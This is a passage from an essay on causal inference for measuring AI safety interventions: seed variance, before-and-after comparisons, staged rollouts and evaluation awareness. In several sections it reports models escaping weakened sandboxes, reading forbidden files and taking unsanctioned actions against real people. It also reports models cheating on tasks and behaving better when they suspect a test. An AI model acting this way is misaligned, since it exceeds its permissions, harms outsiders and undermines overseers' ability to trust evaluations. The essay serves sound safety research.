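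The smaller standard error is suitable for judging whether these four models fail less often than the other four on prompts of this kind. A developer who only has to choose which finished model to release can rely on it, but it doesn't show that the intervention caused the difference.

The standard error responds very differently to extra prompts and extra runs:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
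| 4 treated and 4 untreated runs, 10,000 prompts each | 4.2 points |
| The same runs, 1,000,000 prompts each | 4.2 points |
| The same runs, 100 prompts each | 5.2 points |
| 8 treated and 8 untreated runs, 10,000 prompts each | 3.0 points |
| 4 base models, each with a treated and an untreated branch, 10,000 prompts each | 2.6 points |

The last row assumes that 32/51 of the variation within a recipe comes from the pretraining run, as in the jailbreak study, and that the intervention works equally well on every base model. Comparing two branches of one base model then cancels the variation from pretraining. For a 10-point reduction, the 95% interval would be a reduction of 1.8 to 18.2 points.

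*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) follows this logic by treating the training run as the unit of replication and several checkpoints of one run as repeated measurements. Many other papers report only the error from sampling test questions. According to *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), this error was about ±3.4 points for a benchmark of 1,000 questions, while the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

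Small effects require a great many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation between runs of about 5 points. At that level of variation, it calculates that each group needs 16 runs to establish a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain. These numbers match the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5% significance level,

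$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs.

### One run of each kind

Few developers can afford to repeat their largest runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites a project that pretrained ten models of seven billion weights, at about 15,000 chip-hours each. Frontier models are far larger. With only one treated run and one untreated run, a developer can't estimate the variation between runs from the data. If the standard deviation between runs is 6 points, the standard error of the difference is $6\sqrt{2} \approx 8.5$ points. A true 10-point reduction would then look like an increase about 12% of the time, and a true 3-point reduction about 36% of the time.

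Such reversals happen in practice. In the jailbreak study, comparing two data recipes using one model from each gave the opposite ranking from the full set of models 23.4% of the time. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), on agents that operate computers, reports that its most distinctive claim failed to replicate with more seeds. It estimates that, given the variation it measured, an improvement of the size usually published in its field would have nearly even odds of showing the wrong sign in a single run.

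Developers sometimes use a cheaper substitute for repeated training runs. *SHARD* (2026) presents a safety method for seven models. Its developers couldn't afford to retrain the models with several seeds, so they generated answers five times from the same trained models and acknowledged that this doesn't replace retraining. Repeated answers show how much one trained model's behaviour varies, a part of the uncertainty that more prompts would also have reduced. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses variation among a run's last checkpoints as a proxy for seed noise, which requires assumptions about how the two are related.

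A developer can also measure the variation between seeds on smaller models and assume that it is similar in large ones. The conclusion may depend heavily on that assumption. For example, training Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's two sets of refusal transcripts produced misalignment rates of 15% and about 3%. If each figure comes from a single run, the 12-point gap is 1.4 standard errors when the standard deviation between runs is 6 points, but 4.2 standard errors when it is 2 points. A standard deviation of 2 points may well be closer to the truth, since both models started from the same checkpoint and a rate of 3% can't fall much further, but the two scores aren't enough to confirm this.

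Testing several interventions together in a planned design makes better use of scarce runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) switches several training choices on and off in 16 combinations and trains small models with two seeds per combination. All 32 runs contribute to the estimate for every choice, because half of them have that choice on and half have it off. Testing each choice in a separate experiment would need far more runs for the same precision. The repeated seeds also give a direct measure of the noise, which is much lower than an estimate from one seed per combination had suggested.

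### This recipe and the next

Even a perfect experiment on one training recipe estimates the effect only for that recipe, but a developer usually wants to know whether to use the intervention in the next one. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show how much the effect can depend on the rest of the recipe. They trained a model on documents about a charter of rules for assigning trading ships, and then on example decisions in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After they replaced 2% of the example decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter 13% of the time.

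In another model, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points compared with a control when the next stage of training taught it to imitate examples, but by only 8 points when that stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers. Repeating the first recipe with more random seeds could not have revealed this difference.

The direction of an effect can change too. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, using models they had deliberately misaligned. Two of the methods reduced the tendency to cheat on tasks in about 80% of runs. But all seven increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, more often than they reduced it, and they reduced it in only 12 to 42% of runs.

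Suppose the true effect of an intervention varies between recipes with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that the developer regards the recipes as exchangeable. After four treated and four untreated runs of one recipe, a forecast of the effect in the next recipe has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{4.2^2 + 5^2 + 5^2} \approx 8.2 \text{ points}.$$

The two fives are there because both the old recipe and the new one may differ from the average. Unlimited runs of the old recipe would eliminate only the first term and leave an error of 7.1 points. If the developer instead spread the eight runs over four recipes, with one treated and one untreated run of each, the error would be

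$$\sqrt{\frac{5^2 + 2 \cdot 6^2}{4} + 5^2} \approx 7.0 \text{ points}.$$

Eight runs spread over four recipes would thus predict the next recipe's effect slightly better than infinitely many runs of one recipe. This calculation assumes that the next recipe is exchangeable with the earlier ones. The findings of Baines and colleagues give a developer who is about to replace imitation with reinforcement learning good reason to doubt that assumption.

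## Checkpoints and successive model versions

Repeated training runs are expensive, so developers often use an earlier state of the model in place of an untreated group. They may test checkpoints of one run from before and after an intervention, or compare a new model version with the one it replaces.

Checkpoints from one training run are not exchangeable, because their order matters. A developer who expects failures to become rarer during training would think the failure rate much more likely to fall from 40% at the first checkpoint to 10% at the tenth than to rise from 10% to 40%. Exchangeability would make the two equally probable.

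The problem remains even without a trend, because each checkpoint inherits the weights of the one before. Suppose a run's failure rate changes between checkpoints by independent random amounts with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Neighbouring checkpoints then typically differ by 2 points, but the first and the tenth, nine steps apart, typically differ by $2\sqrt{9} = 6$ points. If the checkpoints were exchangeable, the typical difference would be the same for every pair.

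Ignoring this makes error bars far too small. Suppose the developer applies an intervention that has no effect after the fifth of these ten checkpoints, then compares the average of the first five with the average of the last five. The usual formula for independent observations gives a standard error of about 1.3 points. The true standard deviation of the difference between the averages is 3.7 points, because every random move early in the run carries over to later checkpoints.

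We can still swap the complete histories of two training runs that differ only in their random seeds, but not the early and late checkpoints within either run.

### What a before-and-after comparison assumes

Let $Y_b$ be a model's failure rate before the intervention and $Y_a$ its failure rate afterwards. The observed change has two parts:

$$Y_a(1) - Y_b(0) = \underbrace{[Y_a(1) - Y_a(0)]}_{\text{effect}} + \underbrace{[Y_a(0) - Y_b(0)]}_{\text{drift}}.$$

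The drift is the change that would have happened without the intervention. A before-and-after comparison gives the effect only if the drift is zero, or if the developer knows its size and subtracts it. The developer can't measure the drift from one run, because $Y_a(0)$ is the outcome in a continuation of the run that never took place.

Drift is especially likely when a bad result prompted the intervention. Suppose the failure rates of successive versions vary independently around an average of 15%, and the developer adds a safety intervention only after a version fails at least 25% of the time. Even if the intervention is useless, the next version will fail 15% of the time on average because of regression to the mean, so the intervention will appear to have cut the failure rate by an average of at least 10 percentage points.

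### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos is a line of Anthropic models for vetted organisations. In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often Mythos models left a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems, which it had deliberately weakened for the test. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

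Variation between seeds is unlikely to explain a 36-point drop. Even if runs of one recipe differed with a standard deviation of 6 points, the drop would be more than four standard errors. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, calls the tests controlled, but this refers to the environment in which the models worked, and the models themselves differed in many ways.

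Another version, Mythos 5.1, came between the two. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that version describes it as a new large language model with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, which might well reduce sandbox violations. But it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and was less honest under pressure. An outside tester also saw it exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

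Mythos 5.2 then improved in coding, reasoning and vision, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The evaluation organisation METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. Greater ability could raise or lower the sandbox figure, since a more capable model has less need to leave the sandbox to finish a task but can find more ways out. The new model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which is another possible reason for its good behaviour.

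Outsiders don't know which interventions caused the 36-point drop. The card for Mythos 5.1 lists only general ingredients: public web data, public and private data sets, synthetic data from other models, and further training towards the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful difference between the training section of the 5.2 card and those of its predecessors. Like the earlier fall in blackmail, the drop is the combined result of everything Anthropic changed, in this case over two releases.

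The choice of test can also exaggerate progress. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it rated the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute later disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. If a developer designs a test around the last model's failures, the next model will probably do better on it even without a targeted intervention.

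Test conditions change too. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was then standard in its cyber tests but no longer is. A later model without internet access would have far less opportunity to affect outsiders, so a lower count would be weak evidence that it behaves better. A fair comparison would require retesting the old model under the new conditions.

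### Branching from one checkpoint

A developer can observe the drift directly by copying a checkpoint, then training some copies with the intervention and giving the others ordinary training of the same length. If the developer assigns the intervention at random, the treated and untreated copies are exchangeable given that checkpoint, just as whole training runs would be.

Suppose a checkpoint fails 30% of the time. After further training, four treated branches fail 22% of the time on average, and four untreated ones 34%. A before-and-after comparison would give a reduction of 8 percentage points, but the effect is a reduction of 12, because ordinary training raised the failure rate by 4. A control that stopped training at the checkpoint would not show that increase. Such an increase is realistic, since Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models less safe.

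Each group needs several seeds because branches with the same start still drift apart. If the late stage of training contributes 19/51 of a variance of $6^2$, as in the earlier example based on the jailbreak study, the standard error with four branches per group is

$$6\sqrt{\tfrac{19}{51}} \cdot \sqrt{\tfrac14 + \tfrac14} \approx 2.6 \text{ points}.$$

Four base models, each with one treated and one untreated branch, gave the same precision as a single checkpoint. Using a single checkpoint saves three pretraining runs, but the result applies only to that checkpoint. The intervention might work better earlier in training, or on a model that had learned something else first.

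The developer should also put both groups through the remaining training stages before the final test, because later stages can weaken or undo an effect. Anthropic could use this design to explain part of the change in the Mythos figures by returning to a checkpoint of Mythos 5.2 and repeating the later training without one of the safety changes. Outsiders can't do this without the weights and the training data.

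### Difference-in-differences

When branching is too expensive, a developer may be able to estimate the drift from models that didn't get the intervention. Suppose a company adds an intervention to one of its two model lines between versions. The treated line's failure rate falls from 40% to 18%, and the other line's falls from 30% to 20%. The *difference-in-differences* method subtracts the second change from the first, which gives $-22 - (-10) = -12$ points.

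Let $G = 1$ for units that get the intervention between the two tests and $G = 0$ for the others. The central assumption is *parallel trends*:

$$E[Y_a(0) - Y_b(0) \mid G=1] = E[Y_a(0) - Y_b(0) \mid G=0].$$

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that the treated and untreated groups would have changed by the same amount on average if neither had received the intervention. The treated group's average change combines the effect of the intervention with the drift that would have happened anyway. Under parallel trends, the developer can estimate that drift from the untreated group's change and subtract it, which leaves the average effect on the treated group. The method also assumes that the intervention hadn't already affected the treated group's first result, as it could have if the older version had taken part in a pilot.

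This requires a different kind of comparability from ignorability. The treated line can start with a higher failure rate, as it does here, as long as the average untreated changes are alike. But the assumption depends on how one measures change:

| What the two lines would have had in common | Treated line's predicted rate without the intervention | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| The same fall in percentage points | 30.0% | −12.0 points |
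| The same proportional fall | 26.7% | −8.7 points |
| The same fall in log-odds | 28.0% | −10.0 points |

The log-odds of a rate $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$. The four observed rates are the same in every row, so we can't tell from them which row is right. If the two lines had moved in parallel on one of these scales over several earlier releases, the developer would have some reason to expect them to keep doing so. That reason is weak if the developer chose the treated line because of an unusually bad recent score, since regression to the mean would then affect only that line.

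The Mythos figures don't allow such a calculation. Opus 5.5, from another of Anthropic's lines, left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes it as an upgrade to Opus 5, so one would need the rate for Opus 5 on the same test. One would also need to know that Opus 5.5 had not received the intervention, because otherwise subtracting one line's change from the other's would remove much of the effect along with the drift. The choice of scale would also matter a great deal, because a line that started at 10% could not have fallen by 36 percentage points.

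Random variation between runs is another obstacle. If each of the four versions comes from a separate run and the standard deviation between runs is 6 points, the standard error of a difference-in-differences is $\sqrt{4 \cdot 6^2} = 12$ points, which is as large as the estimated effect in the example of the two lines.

The method works better when there are many units. In 2024, Pietro Lesci and colleagues applied it within single training runs in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. Their units were pieces of training text, the treatment was training on a given piece, and the outcome was how well the model predicted that piece at later checkpoints. Predictions improve during training even for texts the model has never seen, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate memorisation. If a training text's average log-probability per token rises from −3.0 to −2.4, while the average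 for held-out texts rises from −3.0 to −2.6, then general progress accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 increase and memorisation for the other 0.2.

Parallel trends is much more plausible for these texts than for two model lines. If the training data is in random order, there is no reason to expect the texts in one batch to be easier to learn than those in another. Lesci and colleagues used the Pythia models, the family that *PolyPythias* later extended to more seeds. They found that memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, that it depended on data order and learning rate, and that smaller models could be used to predict it in larger ones. The held-out texts aren't wholly untreated, since training on any text changes the weights the model uses for every text. The estimate therefore measures what the model learned about a particular text beyond what it learned about text in general.

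*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci et al., 2025) uses an arbitrary cutoff instead of a time trend. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, ranks candidate word pieces and adds a fixed number of the top ones to its vocabulary. Pieces just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so they can serve as treated and untreated units. In a small model, being in the vocabulary raised the probability of a piece's characters by up to 17 times. Both studies estimate effects within trained models, without a second training run, but neither shows how a different seed would have changed the results.

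### Interventions given in stages

Developers often test a model midway through training and use the result to decide what to do next. Suppose some models get a first round of safety training, $Z_1 = 1$, and a test then flags some models as unsafe, $X = 1$. The developers give some models a second round, $Z_2 = 1$, and are more likely to do so if the test flagged them. The outcome $Y$ is failure in a final test.

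Saarela and colleagues discuss the same problem using the example of HIV patients. The doses are two rounds of the drug AZT, the intermediate result is anaemia at a re-examination, and the outcome is the amount of virus at the end. A patient's unobserved underlying immune function affects both anaemia and the outcome. AZT can also cause anaemia, and doctors consider anaemia when deciding on the second round.

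To estimate the effect of the second dose, one can compare models with the same first dose and the same test result. Such models are exchangeable between groups if the team had no other information about them. Comparing treated and untreated models with the same test result can give a biased estimate of the first dose's effect, because that dose may have changed the result.

Suppose half of all models are fragile and fail the final test 50% of the time, and half are robust and fail it 10% of the time. Nobody can tell which are which. The first dose halves a model's chance of being flagged, but has no effect on the final test. No model gets a second dose, and the team assigns the first one at random:

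| | No first dose | First dose |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile models flagged | 80% | 40% |
| Robust models flagged | 20% | 10% |
| All models flagged | 50% | 25% |
| Final failures among flagged models | 42% | 42% |
| Final failures among unflagged models | 18% | 26% |
| Final failures among all models | 30% | 30% |

Among unflagged models, the useless dose seems to raise the failure rate by 8 points. An untreated model that isn't flagged is probably robust, but a treated one may be a fragile model that went unflagged because of the dose, so the two aren't exchangeable. The comparison of all models is correct. The bias comes entirely from matching on the test result, and random assignment can't prevent it.

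Saarela and colleagues found the same bias in a simulation in which neither dose affected the outcome. Among simulated patients with anaemia, the outcome averaged 1.36 for those who had received the first dose and 1.00 for those who hadn't. Among patients without anaemia, the averages were 3.21 and 2.30. These gaps appeared even when the doses were assigned at random, although every treatment group then averaged about 1.65 overall.

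The correct formula uses the intermediate result without treating it as a fixed feature of the model:

$$E[Y(z_1, z_2)] = \sum_x E[Y \mid Z_1 = z_1, Z_2 = z_2, X = x] \Pr(X = x \mid Z_1 = z_1).$$

In ordinary standardisation, the weights are the same for treated and untreated units. Here the weights depend on the first dose, because that dose affects how many models get flagged. The formula requires the first dose to be independent of the models' hidden features, and the second dose to be independent of those features given the first dose and the test result. Together, these conditions are called sequential randomisation.

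Now suppose that both doses work. With two doses, flagged models fail 30% of the time and unflagged ones 10%, and the test flags 25% of models that had the first dose. With no doses, the failure rates are 60% and 20%, and the test flags 50%. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
E[Y(1,1)] &= 0.25 \cdot 0.3 + 0.75 \cdot 0.1 = 0.15, \\
E[Y(0,0)] &= 0.50 \cdot 0.6 + 0.50 \cdot 0.2 = 0.40.
\end{aligned}$$

Two doses reduce the failure rate by 25 points. If half the models got the first dose, the test flagged 37.5% of models overall. Using that share as the weight in both lines would give failure rates of 17.5% and 35%, a reduction of only 17.5 points, because this calculation leaves out the benefit of having fewer flagged models.

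Directly comparing the models that got two doses with those that got none can be even worse. Suppose the team gives the second dose to 80% of flagged models and 20% of unflagged ones. Flagged models then make up 57% of those with two doses but only 20% of those with none, so the failure rate is 21% with two doses and 28% with none, an apparent reduction of about 7 points.

One can also correct this by weighting each model by the inverse of its probability of getting the second-stage treatment it actually got. Among models with two doses, a flagged one counts $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times and an unflagged one $1/0.2 = 5$ times. This restores the proportions of 25% and 75%, and so the correct rate of 15%. Weighting doesn't require modeling how the outcome depends on each intermediate result. Saarela and colleagues warn that when analysts do model this dependence, convenient choices of statistical models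 for the separate stages may be incompatible with the treatment having no effect, so the analysis can find an effect where none exists.

Both corrections need positivity. If the team gives the second dose to all flagged models and no others, it can't calculate the 15%, but it can still evaluate its own rule. If unflagged models with only the first dose fail 12% of the time, the rule leads to a failure rate of $0.25 \cdot 0.3 + 0.75 \cdot 0.12 = 16.5\%$. To find out whether a second dose for everyone would do better, the team would have to give it to some unflagged models, preferably chosen at random.

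## Deployments and the step from tests to use

After training, a developer can change how a model behaves by adding a monitor, a filter or a standing instruction, for example. The units are then deployments, or the users and conversations within them. Treated and untreated units can share the same weights, which removes differences caused by random training seeds, but they may differ in who uses the model and for what. Even when the units are comparable, a test result may not hold in real use.

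### Customers who choose their own safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations have direct access to it. If Mythos had fewer incidents per conversation, that would not show that looser safeguards are safer, because the vetting may have excluded the riskiest users. Positivity also fails, because no unvetted user has direct access to Mythos. A comparison among vetted organisations alone would still be biased if they used Mythos for the tasks that Fable blocks.

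Customers can also select themselves. Suppose a developer offers an optional monitor that does nothing. Half of its customers are cautious organisations, where 1% of conversations fail, and the other half are careless ones, where 5% do. If 80% of the cautious and 20% of the careless organisations switch the monitor on, the failure rates are

$$0.8 \cdot 1\% + 0.2 \cdot 5\% = 1.8\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.2 \cdot 1\% + 0.8 \cdot 5\% = 4.2\%,$$

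so the monitor seems to prevent more than half of all failures. If organisations instead switched it on after a bad incident, it would probably look harmful. The developer can record each customer's industry and past incidents, but caution is harder to record.

### Staged rollouts

A developer can release a safeguard to a few customers first and to the rest later. If volunteers go first, the early group is again self-selected. If the developer randomizes the order, the customers who have the safeguard in a given week are comparable with those still waiting for it, but it is easy to analyse the data wrongly.

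Suppose a new jailbreak is spreading, so that the failure rate without a filter rises by 2 points a week. The filter halves the rate, and a third of the organisations, drawn at random, receive it each week from the second week on:

| Week | Organisations with the filter | Failures with it | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | 2% |
| 2 | One third | 2% | 4% |
| 3 | Two thirds | 3% | 6% |
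| 4 | All | 4% | – |

The average failure rate is $(1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 3 + 3 \cdot 4)/6 = 3.3\%$ over the weeks that organisations spent with the filter, and $(3 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 6)/6 = 3.3\%$ over the weeks without it. The filter appears useless because most of the weeks with it came late, when attacks were more common. Comparing organisations within the same week gives the right answer, but this is possible only in weeks 2 and 3.

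### Randomising by user or organisation

Randomising each conversation separately gives the most units, but conversations can affect one another. If an assistant keeps notes on each user, a conversation with a safety instruction may leave notes that make the next one safer even without the instruction. The comparison then understates the effect, as it does when untreated models train on text from treated ones. A developer can keep this influence within one treatment group by randomising by user, or by organisation if colleagues share a memory.

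The price is a loss of precision, because conversations in one organisation tend to resemble each other, as answers from one model do. If each organisation has $m$ conversations, and a share $\rho$ of the variance in outcomes lies between organisations, the variance of the estimated effect is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

than it would be for independent conversations. With 100 organisations, 1,000 conversations in each and $\rho = 0.01$, the factor is about 11, so the 100,000 conversations are worth only about 9,100 independent ones. At a failure rate of around 5%, the standard error of the difference between two equal groups is then 0.46 points instead of 0.14.

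Attackers cause interference that such grouping may not contain, because a filter on some accounts can push attacks onto others. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed each week, spread evenly over all accounts, and the developer puts a filter on a random half of them. If 400 of the 500 successful attacks on the filtered half move to unfiltered accounts, the counts become 100 and 900. The filter then seems to stop 89% of attacks, although the total is still 1,000. If the developer filters every account, attackers can no longer switch to unfiltered ones, so they look for a way around the filter. If 600 attacks a week eventually succeed, the true reduction is 40%. To measure that effect, the developer would have to randomise populations that attackers can't easily move between, such as separate products, and keep measuring for long enough to see attackers adapt.

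### Can a model tell a test from real use?

Many safety experiments avoid these problems by using tests, where the developer controls who gets which treatment. This leaves open whether a test case is exchangeable with a case in real use under the same treatment, which is external exchangeability. In Dawid's notation, if $F$ is the setting (test or use), the condition is again $Y \perp F \mid Z$.

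A model's ability to recognise tests, known as *evaluation awareness*, threatens this condition. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. They measured success by the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

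This measurement was also confounded. Transcripts of real use come from many models, and some models' transcripts look more natural than others'. When six models each judged real conversations produced by all six, every judge found those of Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Which model had produced a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, although all the transcripts were real, and could change the ranking of the judges. Regenerating the last few messages with another model didn't remove the problem, so Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the same model family as the judge, or adjusting the scores.

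A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activations. Counting how often a model mentions a test therefore gives a lower bound on how often it recognizes one.

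AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility doesn't mean that the model believed it or acted on it. But in 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's own audit found internal signs that evaluation awareness had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic estimated neither the size nor the direction of the resulting change in behaviour, both of which readers would need to correct the test results.

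More realistic tests would help up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of the institute's own work with Claude Code, a coding agent, to separate two causes of a model's suspicion that it is being tested: the environment and the task. A developer can make the environment more lifelike. But some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use, and a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test whenever it is given such a task.

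### Experiments that vary awareness

Researchers can test whether awareness matters by changing it while keeping the task the same. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task that tempts a model to cheat. Some prompts began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

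| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Difference | 23 points | 46 points |

One sentence doubled the apparent improvement between the versions. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop from 34% to 7% is large. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with an exploitable flaw, although it had hardly ever cheated in most of the environments built to detect cheating.

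OpenAI's models showed a different pattern. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable decisions from real use. All six did worse in the tests, so these tests would make a model look less safe than it is in use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large difference. Naming the correct objective shifted the results in the opposite direction from naming a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about the objective.

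A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 security incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

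The wording of the cue also matters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a marker in its output that is highly sensitive to signs of evaluation. Telling the model that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. A developer who adds "this is a real deployment" to a test, sees no change and concludes that awareness doesn't matter may have used a cue that doesn't work.

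### How a perfectly randomised test can mislead

Suppose untreated models fail 10% of the time everywhere. Models with a safety intervention fail 1% of the time when they suspect a test and 8% of the time otherwise. If $a$ is the share of cases in which a treated model suspects a test, the intervention reduces the failure rate by

$$10 - [1 \cdot a + 8(1-a)] = 2 + 7a \text{ percentage points}.$$

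The effect is 9 points in tests that the models always recognise, and 2 points in real use if they never suspect a test there. If the developer assigned the intervention at random to thousands of models, with no interference and an equal number of seeds in each group, the treated and untreated models are exchangeable and 9 points is the correct answer for tests. More models or more test cases would only narrow the interval around 9.

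Such tests can also lead to the wrong choice between interventions. Suppose a second intervention lowers the failure rate from 10% to 4% whether or not the model suspects a test. In use, it lowers the rate by 6 points and the first intervention by only 2, but the first looks better in tests, where it lowers the rate by 9 points. A developer who tries many interventions and keeps those with the best test scores will tend to keep ones that work mainly when the model suspects a test.

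It may seem enough to discard every case in which the model voiced suspicion. But the intervention may itself make a model more suspicious, or less willing to mention its suspicions. The cases that remain would then differ between the two groups, for the same reason that matching on a midway test result biased the estimated effect of the first dose. It is better to randomise the cue together with the intervention, which gives four groups:

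| Failure rate | Cue suggests a test | Cue suggests real use |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 10% | 10% |
| Treated | 1% | 8% |

If the cues fully control what the models believe, the right-hand column gives the effect of 2 points. If a model doubts the cue half the time, its failure rate in that column will be 4.5% and the effect will appear to be 5.5 points. The design can show that awareness matters, but it gives the effect in use only if a model that believes the cue acts as it would in a real deployment.

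Randomising the intervention in real use avoids this assumption. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company monitors models in deployment as well as testing them. But serious failures may be rare. If one conversation in 100,000 fails, an experiment needs about 4.7 million conversations per group for an 80% chance of detecting that an intervention halves the rate, and more if conversations within an organisation are similar. A developer would also have to leave some users without a safeguard that might protect them.

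### Hierarchical models and shrinkage

Test results usually cover several tasks or models, with little data on each. A *hierarchical model* uses the data from all of them to improve the estimate for each one. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for this, especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

Let $\delta_j$ be the true reduction in failures on task $j$, and let $\hat\delta_j$ be the estimate from that task alone, with standard error $s_j$. If the analyst judges the $\delta_j$ exchangeable, in a series of tasks that could go on indefinitely, de Finetti's theorem represents them as independent draws from an unknown distribution. Suppose this distribution is normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\omega$, and so are the errors. The best estimate for task $j$ is then

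$$w_j \hat\delta_j + (1 - w_j)\mu, \quad \text{where } w_j = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + s_j^2}.$$

The formula moves each estimate towards the overall mean, which statisticians call *shrinkage* or partial pooling. Suppose the mean reduction is 6 points and $\omega$ is 3 points, and two tasks each show a reduction of 12. On the first, with a standard error of 1 point, $w_j$ is 0.9 and the estimate becomes 11.4. On the second, with a standard error of 6 points, $w_j$ is only 0.2 and the estimate becomes 7.2, because a result that far above the mean is probably in large part luck. The uncertainty about the second task also falls, from 6 points to

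$$\frac{\omega s_j}{\sqrt{\omega^2 + s_j^2}} = \frac{3 \cdot 6}{\sqrt{45}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}.$$

In practice, $\mu$ and $\omega$ are unknown, and the model estimates them from all the tasks at once. This formula isn't exact for the yes-or-no results that Luettgau and colleagues work with, so their software approximates the answer by simulation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all the questions would give 78%, which is closer to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance as midway between the two fields, with a wide interval.

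Pooling can also make the separate estimates more accurate. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, found that jointly analysing two classifiers' results on many data sets reduced the error compared with the usual separate averages. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that, in a benchmark for AI agents, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of results. The prompts within a test may also form groups. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, cluster prompts with similar meanings instead of treating them as independent.

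### Why pooling doesn't remove confounding

Shrinkage deals with random error, which $s_j$ measures. It can't separate the effect from the bias that confounding adds to an estimate.

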